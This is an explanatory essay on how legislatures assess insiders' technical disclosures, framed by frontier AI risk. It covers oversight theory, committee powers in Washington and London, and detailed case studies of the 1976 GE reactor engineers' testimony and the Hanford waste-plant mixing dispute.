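# Can legislatures evaluate technical insider claims about frontier AI risk?

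## What a legislature can do with an insider's technical claim

A technical insider is a current or former employee, contractor or official who knows a technical system from working on it. Engineers have taken concerns about nuclear reactors and airliners to the US Congress, and intelligence staff have done the same with secret surveillance programmes. Since 2024, people who worked at companies building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have told lawmakers in Washington, and more recently in London, that these systems are dangerous or poorly overseen. A disclosure is information about a danger or wrongdoing that an insider gives to a legislature, a regulator, an inspector general or the press.

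Most legislators are not engineers. They have some lawyers, a small staff, legal powers to demand testimony and documents, and very little time. How well they can judge a disclosure depends on those resources and on what the insider claims. Some claims can be checked by reading the right file, others need a second expert, and a few will stay unresolved for years whatever anyone does.

### Why legislatures depend on insiders

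*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), the standard account of how legislatures oversee agencies, divides the work into "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, looking for violations. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide for members and staff, gives the yearly budget hearings as an example. With fire alarms, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect agency decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

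In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik sets out the argument that members of Congress prefer alarms to patrols because they want re-election. On this account, patrols take a lot of work and mostly turn up things that no voter cares about, while alarms leave the monitoring to other people and let members take credit for fixing the problem. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress had chosen the less demanding kind of oversight rather than neglecting it.

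The Congressional Research Service illustrates "fire alarm" oversight, in which legislators respond to problems that others report, with the veterans' hospitals scandal of 2014. CNN and the Department of Veterans Affairs' own inspector general reported long waits for care and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists, and Congress investigated and passed a law. These problems were fairly easy to detect, because anyone with the lists could count the days, and patients and their families could notice the waits themselves. Hardly anyone outside a reactor design office or an AI laboratory can notice a flaw in its work, so the warning has to come from an insider. A legislature that has mostly given up routine monitoring will then have no information of its own to check the warning against.

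Scholars have long disputed whether legislators can learn anything in that position. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) takes a position between those who assume that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators and those who assume that oversight solves the problem. In its model, the amount of usable information depends on institutional details, such as how hard it is to sound the alarm. This makes sense, because a complaint made without effort or risk is weak evidence of how strongly its author believes it. A person who risks a career over a complaint probably does believe it, but may still be mistaken.

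### Four kinds of claim

Suppose that an engineer at a chemical plant goes to her representative about a failing pump, which circulates cooling water around a reaction vessel.

She says that the pump stopped eleven times last year. This is a claim of fact: it states that something happened or exists, and records or measurements can confirm it. A lawyer on the committee staff with no engineering training could settle it in an afternoon by comparing the maintenance log with readings from the pump's running-hours meter, provided that the plant hands over both and nobody has tampered with them.

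She says that a pump with this record makes the plant unsafe. That is a technical judgement, a conclusion about safety drawn from known facts, and assessing it takes expertise. Whether the eleven stops make the plant unsafe depends on the heating rate and the backup arrangements. The stops are a nuisance if a second pump starts within ten seconds and the vessel needs forty minutes to overheat, but they may be much more serious if both pumps depend on one power supply. Two competent engineers reading the same log may still disagree about how much margin is enough.

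She puts the chance that the vessel will burst at one in ten per year. This is a forecast, a claim about what a technology will do or how likely a disaster is, and no existing record can prove it right or wrong. A committee can check how often similar pumps have failed and how she got from that failure rate to her estimate. Waiting to see whether the vessel bursts is a poor test, because even if her estimate were exactly right, the chance of five years without a burst would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent.

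She also says the plant manager knew about the stops and deleted four of them from the log before an inspection. An accusation of misconduct depends on what people knew, what they did and what the rules required of them. Emails, the log's edit history and sworn testimony are relevant evidence, while the physics of the pump hardly matters.

Any of these four claims can be true while the others are false. For example, the pump may be safe even if the manager doctored its log, or dangerous even if the manager is scrupulous. Insiders usually present all four claims together, often in one paragraph of testimony, so proving the easiest one makes the rest seem more credible. Once a committee has shown that somebody altered the log, few people will ask where the one-in-ten figure came from.

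### What an evaluation has to settle

Four questions cover most of what a legislature needs to ask about an insider's technical claim. Did the insider work on the system directly, or only hear about it from others? Are the records genuine and complete? Do those records support the technical conclusion? What does the other side say?

Congress has written guidance on the first two. *Whistleblowers* (2019), a guide from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, lists what staff should ask a federal employee who comes to them: where and how the person got the information, whether there are documents, whether colleagues can corroborate it, and whether an inspector general has already looked. Staff of an oversight committee told GAO that a phone call helps them judge how credible the information is. The list has no question about whether the technical reasoning is right.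 The guide gives investigation a single line, between referral and follow-up, and leaves it to each office's discretion. This is not really a fault in a guide to intake and referral, where most of the work is sorting. One office told GAO that it can receive hundreds of disclosures a year.

A committee can easily skip the last question when the insider is sympathetic. But the employer may hold the fact that decides the matter, such as the existence of the second pump. The employer also has every reason to make the pump sound better than it is, so the committee needs the employer's test records as well as its assurances.

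### The tools and their limits

Congressional inquiries nearly always start with a letter or phone call in which a member or committee asks the agency or company for documents and a briefing. According to the Congressional Research Service, these informal requests are the predominant part of congressional investigations, although the public rarely sees them. Recipients are not obliged to comply, and the Supreme Court observed in 1927 that volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete". An individual member acting without a committee cannot compel anyone to provide more.

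Staff interviews allow deeper questioning. According to the law firm Covington (2025), many witnesses who speak to congressional investigators in private do so in a voluntary "transcribed interview". The compulsory version is a deposition, a recorded interview under oath that committee lawyers can conduct without any member present. In the present Congress, nearly all House standing committees can order a deposition, but only some Senate committees can. This format is probably the best Congress has for testing a technical claim, because counsel can spend hours on one document and check an accusation before anyone repeats it in public. Lying to the investigators is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the witness is not under oath, but an honest technical mistake is not a crime. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and the committee cannot force it to.

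A hearing puts the claim on the public record. Members usually question witnesses in short alternating turns, which suits a claim of fact better than an argument about cooling margins. Unlike a party to a trial, a witness has no right to cross-examine other witnesses or present evidence, so the other side appears only if the committee, or in the House its minority members, invites it. The Congressional Research Service advises committees seeking technical detail to send agency witnesses the questions in advance, which makes it harder to give vague answers.

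If an organisation refuses to cooperate, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The majority party normally controls this power. In the House, most chairs can sign a subpoena alone. In the Senate, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair issue one without the consent of the senior minority member. The demand must fall within the committee's jurisdiction and serve a legislative purpose. Individuals, but not companies, can refuse to give self-incriminating answers. Committees sometimes issue a "friendly subpoena" to a person or body that wants to cooperate but fears breaking a confidentiality rule, and an employee with a non-disclosure agreement may well want one for the same reason. If the documents are technical, the committee still needs someone who can interpret them.

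Lawmakers can learn about secret programmes in classified briefings, closed sessions in which officials give them information they may not repeat. They often may not bring staff. Members of Congress need no security clearance, but the executive branch claims the final say on whether a member needs to know a particular thing. In the Congressional Research Service's reading, classification alone is probably not a legal ground for withholding information from Congress. The weakness of these briefings for evaluating technical claims is that the officials who run the programme also explain it, and a member who doubts the explanation cannot take it to an outside engineer.

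A committee can also refer the claim to another body. An inspector general is an official inside a US government agency who investigates complaints and reports to both the agency and Congress. The inspector general's office has auditors, investigators and access to the agency's files, but GAO points out that it can only recommend changes to the agency head. GAO also audits programmes at Congress's request. Federal employees can also go to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency. If the Office finds a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing, it sends the allegation to the head of the accused agency, who investigates and reports back. The Office then judges whether the findings look reasonable and lets the insider comment. These routes exist only for the federal government and the contractors and grantees it pays, so an employee of a private company with no federal money has no inspector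 general to turn to.

The last tool is the outside technical adviser, an expert or expert body that helps the legislature assess a technical question but is not on its permanent staff. A 1970 law lets committees of Congress hire consultants, though chamber rules limit the contracts and require approvals. Committees can also borrow specialists from federal agencies or set up an expert commission. A borrowed specialist, however, may come from the agency under investigation or expect to work for the industry later. The outside adviser is the only tool in the list whose whole purpose is to test the insider's inference. The others mainly produce facts and statements, unless the inspector general or audit office has the right engineers.

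### Compelling evidence in Washington and London

A congressional subpoena is legally enforceable, but enforcement is slow. Either chamber can refer a refusal to the Justice Department for criminal contempt, which carries up to a year in prison. The department claims discretion over such cases, and in practice it does not prosecute an official who refuses on the sitting president's instructions. A conviction punishes the witness but may not produce the documents. A chamber can also sue to enforce the subpoena. The House sued in 2019 for the testimony of Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, and got a closed-door interview under a settlement in May 2021, after several rounds in the appeals court. Congress also has an inherent power to arrest and hold a witness, which neither chamber seems to have used since the 1930s. A private company is in a weaker position to refuse than a White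 House official, since it usually lacks a president's protection.

The UK Parliament has similar formal powers but is much less able to enforce them. Most select committees of the House of Commons, the cross-party groups that scrutinise government departments, can "send for persons, papers and records". The committee as a whole makes the order. It cannot summon ministers or other members of either House, who attend by convention, and it cannot order a government department led by a secretary of state to produce papers. Only the House can demand those, and the government normally has a majority there. If a private witness refuses, the committee reports the refusal to the House, which may find the person in contempt. The House last imprisoned a non-member in 1880 and last fined one in 1666. In 2019 it found Dominic Cummings, the former director of the Vote Leave campaign, in contempt for refusing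 to give evidence to a committee and admonished him, and he became the prime minister's chief adviser that July.

A legislature's power to compel testimony also depends on where the witness is. US House rules let committees subpoena people and entities within the United States, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters. A Commons committee cannot compel a chief executive in California to appear, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook declined one committee's invitations in 2018. British committees therefore rely largely on consent and on the embarrassment that a public refusal causes. They can still offer a willing insider some protection, because parliamentary privilege stops courts from using evidence given to a committee against the witness.

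### Judging a claim and acting on it

A legislature can act on a technical claim without evaluating it. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practices for Working with Whistleblowers* (2025), a training manual for staff of the US House of Representatives, suggests as possible next steps a briefing from the employer, a letter requesting documents, a press release or floor statement, and a hearing with remedial legislation. Several of these can happen before anyone has checked the claim. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on how agencies behave. A hearing that gets a reported problem fixed has done some good, perhaps a lot, but it doesn't establish whether the problem was dangerous.

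A committee can be right to act before it knows whether a claim is correct. If an inspection would stop production for a day and a burst vessel could kill people, the committee should press for the inspection while the engineers are still arguing. A committee may also conclude that a claim is correct and do nothing, because the repair costs too much or the plant is in the chair's district. So whether a law passes is not good evidence of whether the insider was right.

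Legal protection for an insider does not show that the insider's claim is true. US law protects a federal employee who "reasonably believes" that a disclosure shows a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The test is whether the belief is reasonable, so an employee can meet it and still be wrong about the technical facts.

Motive works in a similar way. The engineer may resent a lost promotion, be suing the plant, or want to sell a book, and she may also be frightened that someone will die. Employers tend to point to resentment or self-interest, and supporters to her fear for others. It makes sense to consider her motives when a claim rests on her word alone, such as her account of a private conversation with the manager, but a grudge doesn't change the reading on the running-hours meter.

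## Three General Electric engineers and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1976

On 2 February 1976 Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned from the nuclear energy division of General Electric (GE) in San Jose, California, which designed boiling water reactors. They were middle managers who had spent most of their working lives building and promoting nuclear power. Time reported that they called in the press to announce that they would work full time for a California ballot measure to curb new reactors. In his resignation letter Minor (1976) told his manager that reactors and the storage of their waste were unsafe, and that nobody could prevent major accidents.

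Three weeks earlier, Robert Pollard had resigned from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civil reactors. He had coordinated its review of the Indian Point plants in New York State. According to the NRC, its chairman, William Anders, first heard of the resignation from Mike Wallace of CBS during a filmed interview, a few minutes after Pollard had handed his resignation letter to his supervisor. The CSIT Newsletter's *News, notes, & comment* (1976) reported Pollard's charge that the Indian Point plants were unsafe in design and construction and could have accidents that would kill many people. He also accused NRC managers of ignoring their own staff's views.

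Time's *Weighing the Evidence* carried a reply from Charles Luce, chairman of Consolidated Edison, which owned the plants. He pointed out that the plant had run for twelve years without harming the public. This was a poor answer because only the oldest of the three reactors had been in service that long, and the NRC was refusing to let it run again until the company finished safety improvements.

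Senator John Pastore invited all four engineers to testify before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which he chaired. Ralph Nader, a prominent opponent of atomic power, wrote in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale* that Pastore had been its leading booster in the Senate for two decades. The hearings ran from 18 February to 4 March, and the committee's printed record, *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), fills 1,797 pages. The three GE engineers testified jointly on cracked components, control rods, emergency cooling and containment, among other subjects. Pollard's technical points mostly concerned Indian Point, including the protection of its electrical systems.

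### How the Mark I containment works

A containment is the leak-tight structure around a reactor that must hold in steam and radioactive material if a pipe breaks. Most pressurized water reactors, the main rival to GE's boiling water reactors, have a large "dry" containment with enough room for the steam. Boiling water reactors have a larger cooling system, which makes a dry containment expensive, so GE sold a smaller containment, the Mark I, that uses water to keep the pressure down.

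The reactor sits in a chamber called the drywell. Large vents run from the drywell into a ring-shaped steel chamber called the torus, where they end several feet below the surface of a pool of water. If a pipe breaks, steam fills the drywell, pushes through the vents and condenses in the pool. Condensed steam takes up very little space, so the pressure stays low enough for a small containment to withstand.

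GE and a California utility had tested the idea between 1958 and 1962, mainly to find out what pressure a containment would have to hold. The designers did not properly allow for the motion of the water. After a break, the escaping steam first drives the gas that fills the drywell into the pool. The gas cannot condense, so it forms a large bubble that pushes down on the torus and then throws the water up against whatever is above it. Once the gas has gone, the steam condenses in bursts, called chugging, which jerk the ends of the vents sideways and pound the walls.

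Bridenbaugh knew this problem first-hand because he had managed GE's reassessment of the Mark I from early 1975 until he resigned. In *Prepared Direct Testimony of Dale G. Bridenbaugh on Behalf of Suffolk County*, Bridenbaugh (1982) described how engineers found the missing loads. Around 1971 or 1972, a relief valve at the Würgassen plant in Germany discharged steam into the pool and caused a small rupture in a plate at the pool's boundary. Similar discharges shook the pool structures and damaged pipe supports at plants in Switzerland and the United States. GE then built a one-third-scale rig to test a newer containment, the Mark III, and the tests revealed the forces a pipe break would produce. When he testified, Bridenbaugh was a paid witness against a plant's licence, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* confirms his central point that the original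 Mark I design had not explicitly included these loads.

The omission mattered because the loads would occur during the accident the containment is meant to control. A torn torus could let radioactive steam escape and drain the pool that supplies the emergency core sprays.

None of this was secret within the industry by 1976. The NRC had written to the plants' owners about it in April 1975, and 16 utilities with 24 reactors had asked GE for help. Sandford (1975), in *Mark I Containment Program Status Report*, told the NRC on behalf of an Iowa utility that the utility's plant could keep running unmodified. Both sides therefore accepted the underlying fact before the engineers testified. They still disagreed about whether the plants were safe enough to run while their owners worked out how large the loads were, which was a technical judgement.

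### Who checked the claims

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a task group to review Pollard's points and held discussions with the three GE engineers. In a letter to a member of Congress, it reported that the regulatory process was already adequately considering all these concerns and that Pollard's technical points were not new (NRC, 1976). The agency was judging its own past decisions, and Pollard had accused it of handling such decisions badly.

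Anders also asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) to review the engineers' claims, which it divided among five working groups. The ACRS is a panel of specialists that the law requires to examine every application for a reactor licence. It was independent of the NRC's staff, but it advised the same commission and had already reviewed the plants in question. By contrast, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress later created for nuclear weapons sites, is outside the department it oversees.

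One group met in public on 25 March, and its transcript, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Working Group No. 4* (1976), contains GE's rebuttal. Gail Ross of GE argued that the "exhaustive efforts to discredit" the industry had not produced a single new issue. He added that GE did not materially disagree with the NRC staff's answers. The list of participants included the regulator, GE, its competitors and the plants' owners, but none of the four engineers. The chairman had received no requests to make a statement and offered a short slot to anyone who wanted to speak.

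"Not new" is a good reply to an accusation of concealment but not to a claim that a plant is unsafe, because engineers can know about a defect for years without fixing it. The ACRS explained in its April 1976 list of general safety problems that it had marked some items "resolved" only in an administrative sense, and that their technical evaluation was unfinished.

The Joint Committee's staff noticed a weakness in this defence. The ACRS had testified that the issues were "for the most part" not new to it. George Murphy, the Joint Committee's executive director, asked in writing why it had added the qualification. Moeller (1976) replied for the ACRS in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony*, which listed six issues that were at least partly new to it. The NRC staff had considered four of them, decided they were not a problem and never told the ACRS. A fifth concerned standardising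 control rooms.

The sixth was the core spray, which showers water over the fuel after a pipe break. The GE engineers had told the committee that GE tested the spray cold, and that European tests suggested steam might keep the water from reaching the fuel. Pat Marriott of GE conceded part of this at the March meeting. GE measured the spread of the spray in air at room temperature, with fans imitating the rising steam. A Swedish manufacturer had found in 1974 that steam could narrow the cone of water from a nozzle. When GE tested its own nozzles, the cone narrowed a good deal with some and hardly at all with others.

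Marriott argued that this made little difference. A typical reactor had two separate spray systems, each with 130 nozzles whose sprays overlapped, and in all but the earliest reactors water rising from below would cool the fuel even if the sprays did nothing. He called the claim that the sprays had to work within seconds "nonsense", since the reactor would cool itself for the first 30 or 40 seconds. These are serious arguments, and the NRC staff accepted them, subject to some further study of the very early reactors. But GE had not finished measuring how neighbouring sprays interact in steam, and the ACRS had never received the minutes of a September 1974 meeting at which GE and the regulatory staff discussed the subject. The engineers were right about the tests but probably overstated how quickly the fuel would melt if a spray failed.

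Robert Sobon of GE did not deny the new loads on the containment. He argued that designers assume unlikely accidents and weaker materials than they use, which gives reactors safety margins large enough for engineers to study a new problem without undue risk to the public. Small-scale tests had supported continued operation while larger tests went on. The owners had also begun to keep the drywell at a slightly higher pressure than the torus. This pushes water down out of the vents, so that a pipe break would disturb the pool less violently.

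Murphy also asked how many unresolved safety problems a plant could have before it should stop running. Moeller sorted problems into five classes by likelihood and consequence. He said a plant could have many minor ones, but only a few that might lead to a serious though improbable accident, because their risks add up. He acknowledged that the decision rested mainly on engineering judgement and that nobody had a fully quantitative rule. This was probably the most useful thing the committee learned, because it showed that "safe enough" had no fixed definition a layman could look up.

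One factual claim was much easier to settle. At the 24 February hearing, someone had raised a report that ACRS members were "appalled" in 1970 by the electrical systems at Indian Point 2. The ACRS searched its minutes and found that its members had been dissatisfied with the layout and that the owner had then made several changes, but it did not find the word "appalled".

### An expert committee that promoted the industry

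Few committees of Congress have been as well equipped for such questions as the Joint Committee. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 history of the committee, describes its advantages. The committee had about 20 staff at a time when a 1946 law limited most standing committees to four professionals and six clerks. It could also hire consultants and technicians and use the agencies' personnel. Its members came from both chambers and often stayed for many years. They were legally entitled to be "fully and currently informed" about atomic energy, and they saw secret data that other committees could not get.

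The committee was also committed to developing nuclear power. The scholars Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, whose 1961 study the Congressional Research Service draws on, thought this "positive sense of mission" was its essential feature. For most of its life the committee worked closely with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the technology until a 1974 law split the two jobs. Because the committee had encouraged the programme that built the Mark I, it was partly reviewing its own decisions when it examined the design.

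Some of Murphy's questions were friendly, such as how much confidence the public could have in the quality of the NRC staff's reviews. Moeller answered that it could have confidence. Others were unfriendly, such as whether the NRC staff had ever toned down safety problems when reporting to the ACRS. Moeller recalled a few cases in which the staff could have spoken up earlier or more clearly, and acknowledged that some of them liked to have a solution nearly ready before they reported a problem. His answer modestly supports Pollard's complaint about the agency. An ordinary committee with no engineers might not have known to ask whether the staff toned down problems.

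So the charge of bias does not justify throwing out the committee's work, but it is relevant to the committee's choice of reviewers. The committee had the power to hire its own reactor engineers, yet the detailed reviews came from the NRC, its advisory panel and GE, all of which had approved or sold the design.

### What came out later

The work on the Mark I went on for six more years. Northern States Power Company (1976) reported in May that modifications at its Monticello plant in Minnesota had more than doubled the margin against upward loads. In 1978 NRC lawyer Stephen Lewis told a licensing board that agency staff were still assessing results from a one-fifth-scale model at a national laboratory. By 1979 the NRC had classed the loads as an "Unresolved Safety Issue". Its main evaluation, *Safety Evaluation Report Mark I Containment Long-Term Program* (1980), left four technical areas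 open, and the NRC closed the issue with a supplement in August 1982.

The engineers' factual claim therefore held up, and it was serious enough for owners to alter their plants. It is harder to say whether the reactors should have stopped operating in the meantime. No American Mark I has had the large pipe break that would have tested the structure, and the ACRS thought a sudden complete break very improbable. So the lack of an accident doesn't prove the margins were adequate.

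An older document, *Pressure-Suppression Containments* (Hanauer, 1972), then came to light. In it, Stephen Hanauer, a senior technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, had advised colleagues on 20 September 1972 that the safety disadvantages of such containments outweighed their advantages. He proposed that the agency discourage the design and stop accepting it for construction permits after a date perhaps two years away, but he did not propose closing existing plants. Hendrie (1972), a senior official on the regulatory staff, granted that dry containments had the advantage of "brute simplicity". But he wrote that the industry and its regulators had accepted pressure suppression so thoroughly that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power".

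Joseph Hendrie's objection in that passage is about licences and turmoil, and he does not argue that Hanauer had the engineering wrong. By 1978 members of Congress were discussing the memo, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) answered it with *Technical update on pressure suppression type containments*. A Senate subcommittee planned a hearing that year, but Hendrie, by then a commissioner, broke his jaw, and then the Three Mile Island accident caused further delay. Senators questioned Hendrie and Hanauer in February 1980, according to a letter Hendrie wrote for the NRC (1980).

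The memo would have been valuable in 1976, because it showed that a senior regulator had independently come to doubt the design years before any of the engineers resigned. None of Murphy's ten written questions to the ACRS mentioned it. The committee's right to be fully informed did not help much if officials failed to volunteer a document and nobody knew to ask for it.

The Joint Committee lost its legislative powers in January 1977, and Congress abolished it that August. The campaign group Common Cause had called it a "huckster" for the nuclear industry in 1976. Other committees had been taking over parts of its jurisdiction since 1974, so the hearings were at most one cause of its abolition. Bridenbaugh stayed in the field as a consultant, and the Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's advisory body on technical questions, included him in a workshop for its 1981 report *Nuclear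 Powerplant Standardization*.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The cores of three reactors with Mark I containments melted, the containments leaked, and hydrogen explosions wrecked reactor buildings. The accident is poor evidence about the loads the GE engineers described, though many people took it as proof that they had been right. Those loads come from the rush of gas and steam after a large pipe break. At Fukushima the pumps lost power, and heat, steam and hydrogen built up over hours and days. A small containment leaves less room for all three, and a pool that nobody can cool eventually stops condensing steam. The accident therefore better supports Hanauer's general doubts about the design. It also showed that Minor's fear of a major accident was reasonable, but not how likely one had been at an American plant in 1976.

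## Mixing vessels at the Hanford nuclear waste plant, 2010 to 2015

In July 2010 the engineer Walter Tamosaitis wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board about a waste plant under construction at Hanford, in Washington State. The Board had neither approved nor sold the design it had to judge, unlike the reviewers of the GE engineers' claims.

Hanford made plutonium for nuclear weapons from the Second World War through the Cold War. The work left 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, and 67 of them have reportedly leaked, according to testimony in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Whistleblower Retaliation at the Hanford Nuclear Site* (2014). The Energy Department hired the engineering company Bechtel to build a plant that would mix the waste into molten glass and seal it in containers for permanent disposal.

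### Why the waste has to keep moving

The waste is a slurry about as thick as ketchup, containing solid particles of many sizes and densities. In the plant's design, most of it goes first to a pretreatment building, where large vessels hold it while other equipment separates out the most radioactive part. Much of this equipment sits in "black cells", sealed rooms that nobody can enter once the plant starts up.

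An ordinary stirrer would eventually need repair, so the designers chose pulse jet mixers, which have no moving parts inside the vessel. Each mixer is a vertical tube standing in the waste. Suction draws waste up into the tube, and compressed air then drives it out through a nozzle near the floor. The jet is supposed to stir up whatever has settled there.

If the jets are too weak, the heaviest particles stay on the vessel floor and build up. Some of them contain plutonium, and enough plutonium in one place could start a nuclear chain reaction, which engineers call a criticality. The waste also gives off hydrogen, which a layer of solids can trap until there is enough to burn or explode. The solids can also interfere with the gauges that control the mixers, and all this equipment has to work for 40 years.

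### An issue closed on paper

Tamosaitis worked for URS, Bechtel's main subcontractor, and had managed research and technology for the plant since 2003. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors*, Tamosaitis (2011) described how the project came to declare the mixing problem solved. A team of more than 50 consultants had listed 28 technical issues in 2006, and by late 2009 only mixing remained open. The project missed a September deadline for closing it and was given a new deadline of 30 June 2010. About $5 million of Bechtel's fee depended on closing the issue, with no partial payment.

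In March 2010 Don Alexander, an Energy Department scientist, warned that heavy solids could settle in the vessels. Tamosaitis looked into it, decided there was too little data and recommended more testing. Savannah River National Laboratory reported in June that no more tests were necessary, though Tamosaitis said emails showed Bechtel pressing the lab for that answer. On 30 June a small review team agreed to close every part of the issue except Alexander's. Tamosaitis said his group presented a list of nearly 50 unresolved problems the same day, mostly about mixing. He told the senators that "closure" on this project was an administrative term and that a lot of work could remain afterwards. The government's reactor advisers had used "resolved" in much the same way in 1976.

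Within two days URS took him off the project. It later put him in a basement office with two copying machines and gave him almost nothing to do. His managers told him that Frank Russo, who ran the project for Bechtel, had made the decision. ExchangeMonitor's *Senator Offers Support to WTP Whistleblower* reports that both companies denied punishing him and said they had planned his departure for months. Tamosaitis himself described a plan to move his whole group to another division that week, which partly supports their account. But it doesn't explain why he had to hand over his badge when he arrived to discuss the move. In 2014 Senator Claire McCaskill read out an email that Russo had sent soon after Tamosaitis raised his list: "Walt is killing us. Get him in your corporate office today."

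Tamosaitis tried several official routes. The Energy Department's inspector general dropped his case within weeks because he had also complained to the Labor Department. The Labor Department met with him once and never ruled on his complaint. His 16 July letter to the Board got further than either complaint.

### A board that can inspect but not order

Congress set up the Board in 1988 after revelations of reckless operations at weapons sites, which the government had long shielded from independent oversight (Arms Control Association, *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight*, 2026). The president appoints its five members, who have a staff of engineers and lawyers, plus inspectors based at the sites. The law entitles the Board to "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, personnel and information it considers necessary. It can hold public hearings and take sworn testimony.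 It cannot issue orders, but it can make recommendations to the Energy Secretary, who must answer them publicly and can refuse them.

The Board wrote to the department on 6 January 2010 about weak mixing, six months before it heard from Tamosaitis. Because of this routine "police patrol" oversight, the Board could compare his claim with its own records.

### What the Board found about mixing

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board put written questions to the Department of Energy, held a two-day public hearing in October 2010 and collected opinions from laboratories and consultants. In December, its five members unanimously approved the resulting Recommendation 2010-2, *Pulse Jet Mixing at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2010).

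The most damaging evidence came from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which had done much of the testing for the project. Its first tests predicted inadequate mixing in some vessels. The project team then relaxed the test criterion, so that the jets only had to clear the vessel floor instead of lifting all the solids off it. The design met this weaker standard in small tanks filled with imitation waste. The laboratory doubted that the imitation was close enough to real waste, and warned that the plant might mix less well than the tests suggested.

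It also saw no sound basis for using a small vessel to predict how a full-sized one would behave. A particle sinks as fast in a small tank as in a large one, but the jets in the large tank have to carry it further. On 1 July 2010, just as Tamosaitis was losing his job, an independent review team working for the department had raised similar doubts about the lack of large-scale tests.

The Board concluded that the tests did not establish with confidence that the mixers would work at full scale, though it did not claim that they would fail. It asked for large-scale tests early enough to influence the design of the vessels, using imitation waste that covered the full range of what was in the tanks. It also wanted the department to check its computer models against those tests and to show that it could take representative samples, since an operator who draws only the light particles from a vessel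 will not know that plutonium is collecting at the bottom.

Before the hearing, the Department of Energy had not identified any concern about solids accumulating. At the hearing, it promised to finish the relevant large-scale tests before installing the vessels in the pretreatment building. It settled its plan for carrying out the recommendation in November of the following year, after long discussions with the Board's staff (Department of Energy, 2011).

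The Board backed Tamosaitis's main concern, that the project needed large-scale tests, but its recommendation did not go through his list of nearly 50 problems. He therefore overstated the Board's support when he told the Senate that it had substantiated all his concerns.

### What the Board found about dissent

The second inquiry examined whether people on the project could raise technical problems safely. Two of the Board's lawyers and its deputy technical director led the work. The team interviewed 45 witnesses, read more than 30,000 pages and took sworn testimony in closed hearings. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011), or Recommendation 2011-1, found that managers at both the department and the contractors discouraged technical dissent, especially if it threatened the budget or schedule. It also found that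 the project already knew about the specific problems in Tamosaitis's letter and was tracking them. It explicitly left the question of illegal retaliation to others.

Two of its examples show why this mattered for safety. One concerned deposition velocity, the speed at which radioactive particles in the air settle on the ground. A higher assumed value makes an accident look milder, because more of the material lands before it reaches the public. The department told the project to assume 1.0 centimetre per second. In July 2009 a Bechtel study found that the right value for Hanford was between 0.1 and 0.3, but the department's chief of nuclear safety testified that he never received it. In late 2010 he hired a consultant, who found the same range. After the Board's public hearing, senior department managers rebuked an expert who had declined to defend the official figure there.

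The other example directly concerned the mixing vessels. The project's criticality calculations assumed that no plutonium oxide particle was larger than 10 microns. In August 2010 a report found that this assumption was not cautious enough. Nobody acted on the report until February 2011, when the project tentatively concluded that it might no longer be able to rule out a chain reaction. The contractor running the tanks then stopped work on the affected ones. The Board could establish this delay from the dates on documents, but it took a nuclear engineer to see why the particle size mattered.

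The Energy Department objected that its own 2010 review had reached different conclusions. That review found that most staff felt able to raise concerns, although some feared retaliation. The department also asked to see the Board's investigative files to assess the findings, according to the correspondence listed in *Rec. 2011-1 Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant*. The request was reasonable in principle, since outsiders cannot check a conclusion that rests on confidential testimony. But the department's review had a worse problem, because managers had escorted employees to their interviews.

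In 2012 the department repeated the review with outside experts and found that a significant number of staff were reluctant to raise safety or quality concerns. Bill Eckroade, an official in the office that ran both reviews, told the Senate that the second had picked up things the first had missed. This is good evidence that the Board was right, because it came from the department, which had disputed the Board's finding.

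### What the senators still had to judge

Congress already knew that the project was in trouble. In a 2006 audit, the Government Accountability Office had found that the estimated cost had risen by more than 150 per cent since 2000. Tamosaitis told the Senate that the auditors blamed the contractor's performance, weak oversight by the department and unexpectedly hard technical problems. A committee can learn from such an audit that a project is badly run, but not whether a jet of slurry will lift plutonium off a vessel floor.

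Construction of the pretreatment building stopped in 2012. Tamosaitis, Alexander, the outside reviewers and the Board had all raised the mixing problem, so ENR, an engineering trade publication, gave Tamosaitis too much credit for convincing federal officials that the plant had major flaws.

McCaskill's subcommittee on contracting took Tamosaitis's testimony in December 2011 and held a second hearing on Hanford in March 2014. By then URS had dismissed him and had just fired Donna Busche, the project's manager for environmental and nuclear safety. The ranking Republican blocked them from testifying at the second hearing, according to Northwest News Network's *Hanford Whistleblowers* (2014), so the subcommittee held a public round table with them beforehand. The hearing lasted about an hour and a half, and the two senators present took turns leaving to vote.

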